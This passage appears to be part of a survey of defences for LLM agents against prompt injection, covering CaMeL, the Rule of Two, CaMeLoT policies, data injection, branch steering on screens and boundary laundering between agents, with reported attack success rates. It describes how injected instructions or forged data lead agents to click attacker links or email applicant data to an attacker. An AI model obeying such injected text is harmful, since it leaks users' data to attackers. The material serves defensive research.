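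*The LLMbda Calculus* describes an attempt to avoid this limit. An AgentDojo task asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The program was valid, but it let whoever wrote the file control the agent's actions. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

### What each design rules out

CaMeL is one of the more elaborate designs in this family. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, all designed so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They accept that such agents can't do arbitrary tasks.

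The map-reduce pattern, for example, suits an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model without tools reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but that file can't affect how the agent treats the others.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. It allows an agent working without supervision to have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An email assistant normally has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new.

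Least privilege, an older security principle, gives a program only the access its task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't determine which actions an agent may take, or on whose behalf. David C recommends a version for prompt injection, in which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could.

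| Design | What it forbids | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model sees no tool results | Summarising or answering from what a tool returns |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't change the list of actions | Choosing new tools after reading a document |
| Map-reduce | One document can't affect the handling of another | Judging documents against one another in free text |
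| Dual LLM | The planner can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it can't use tools | Planning from the full text of a document |
| CaMeL (code-then-execute) | The agent can't take steps outside its program or make calls the policy refuses | Following instructions that arrive in a document |
| Context minimisation | The user's original wording can't affect the final reply | Replies that depend on that wording |
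| FIDES | Data with the wrong label can't lead to a consequential call | Acting freely on a stranger's request |
| Rule of Two | No unsupervised session has all three properties | A fully automatic assistant for an open inbox |
| Least privilege | The agent can't use tools or data outside its assigned job | Open-ended work that needs unforeseen access |
| User confirmation | The agent can't take consequential actions alone | Unattended work |

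These designs protect against different things, so a developer may need several. Under plan-then-execute, an injection can't add a tool to the list, but it can change what the agent does with the tools already there. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant can only find and move files, but an injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

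Context minimisation addresses a different problem, where the user's own request contains the attacker's text. A customer service agent might turn the request into a database query and then delete the original wording so that it can't influence how the agent presents the result.

An agent that follows the Rule of Two can still do some damage. For example, an agent that reads the web and posts messages but has no private data can send spam. Meta says the rule targets only the most serious consequences and doesn't replace least privilege. The rule also lets an agent browse the web and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. An injection may still be in the agent's context, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

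Network restrictions alone are weaker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injection can leak data in an ordinary-looking message. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that NemoClaw's sandbox didn't lower the attack success rate.

### When users approve too easily

Approval prompts seem to allow tasks that the other designs make impossible, but their protection depends on what the prompt shows and how closely the user reads it. Claude in Chrome's request, for example, didn't show which element the agent wanted to click. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly accepts a warning.

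Even a careful user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email reply that carries stolen data in invisible characters. They also note that drafts are harder to review through a voice assistant than on a desktop.

A better confirmation prompt could show where the important values came from. CaMeL's tags contain that information, so the prompt in the accountant example could show that the address came from an outside email, which would give the user one fact to check. The framework could also use the tags to ask less often, since it could skip the prompt when all of an action's arguments came from the user.

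### Someone has to write the policy

CaMeL can check a policy reliably, but someone has to decide what the policy should be. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes expert knowledge and that nobody has a method for deriving policies automatically. Users also differ in what they are willing to share. Researchers often avoid the problem by testing CaMeL without policies, as both Foerster and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues did. Their results therefore show what the structure achieves by itself.

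Nikolaou and colleagues make policies easier to state and test. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the planner's program into a map of its possible paths and checks every path before the agent calls a tool. One of its rules reads:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner the offending path and requests a new program.

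CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that an agent handling a security alert closes or escalates the incident ticket before it finishes. The check covers all possible repetitions of a loop by simplifying the loop, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

However, better notation doesn't remove the conflict between security and usefulness. The payment rule would have blocked the fake bill that partly fooled GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but it would also block every genuine bill unless the user typed in the account number and amount. A company could instead keep a list of approved suppliers, which would move the work to whoever maintains the list.

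### False data and honest programs

In agent data injection, the attacker disguises false data as a trusted record without changing the user's task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tests both this attack and ordinary injected instructions against several leading agent defences. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50.0%. The defences mostly separate instructions from data, but these attacks exploit the lack of separation between trusted and untrusted data.

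A system that tracks individual values may be able to protect against a forged sender in an email's body. If the program takes the sender directly from the field that the mail system filled in, text in the body can't change it. But if the program gives the whole email to the quarantined model and asks who sent it, the forged sender may fool the model. The protection therefore depends on how finely the framework divides its data and on whether the planner uses those divisions.

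Tracking information can't help when the attacker is the source the user chose to rely on. *The LLMbda Calculus* examines the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment, which CaMeL's developers consider outside the threats it addresses. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's text check counted this as a successful attack. Other systems that track information had trouble with the same cases, so *The LLMbda Calculus* treats them as a limit of the whole approach.

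### Agents that have to look at the screen

A computer-use agent normally looks at a screenshot, takes one action and looks again. CaMeL's planner can't see the screen, because a web page on it may contain an injection. The planner must therefore plan in advance for whatever might appear, including cookie notices, failed clicks and a browser that is already open.

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues showed that this is possible for many tasks. Their planner writes one long program with fallback branches. A quarantined vision model describes the screen or finds a button, and the program checks the description before acting. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

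They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and reported that it retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Judging by the published counts, that figure is based on the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. The isolated version solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Users can't always retry, because a failed attempt may already have changed files or sent messages.

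The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small model, also depends on repeated attempts. Without isolation, UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark could score automatically. The isolated version solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. The isolated version also used a frontier model as its planner, so isolation probably didn't cause the improvement.

The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

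Isolation stopped injected commands, but not an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans include a step that finds and closes a cookie notice. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the vision model can return the advertisement's position, and the program then clicks it and opens the attacker's site. The attacker misleads the agent about where to perform a planned action, without adding a new one.

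A policy is hard to write for clicks because, unlike an email with a recipient that software can check, a click has only coordinates, and the same click can close a notice or buy a product. Foerster and colleagues compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which caught the fake notice in one type of advertisement but not another. They also had other models review the vision model's answer, but subtle changes to an advertisement's pixels still got through. Stricter checks interrupted too many legitimate tasks.

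The attacker in these tests could predict the user's task and roughly what the program would contain. Most outsiders know less, but an attacker could plan for a step as common as closing a cookie notice without knowing the task. To attack a more specific step, such as a bank transfer, the attacker would have to mislead the vision model several times in the right order.

### When one agent instructs another

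Many systems divide work among several agents, and restricting each agent doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2, without policies. One agent coordinated the work, another read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack.

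An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two planners never received it, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the attacker's text in it, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner received the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

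Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately, so the next planner receives only a name for the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are too close to show much benefit from the new protocol. The Slack example is better evidence because it shows how the guarantee fails.

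A test presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 combined several simpler controls. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, list 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system, and report that four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

- Signed messages with a record of their origin reduced successful injections between agents by 91%.
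- Cleaning text at the boundaries between agents reduced indirect injection by 78%.
- Giving each agent only the tools for its role eliminated attacks that gained extra privileges.
- Monitoring for unusual messages caught 84% of attempts to spread an attack through the coordinating agent.

Paul and Nandy found that 67% of the system's six agents, which must mean four, were vulnerable to at least one action outside their role. Indirect injection through tool results, the route most relevant to an outside attacker, succeeded 43% of the time without the defences. A 78% reduction would leave about 9%, roughly twice the overall rate.

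The 4.2% figure is weaker evidence than a structural guarantee. Cleaning and monitoring have to recognise an attack, so a determined attacker may find wording that gets past them. Paul and Nandy say that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85% of the time against defences with a single mechanism, but their slides include no such figure for the four defences together. Limits on each agent's tools don't have this weakness, because no wording can make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. Signatures help only if they record where the data came from as well as who sent it. In the Slack example, the coordinating agent could have correctly signed a request that still contained the attacker's instruction.
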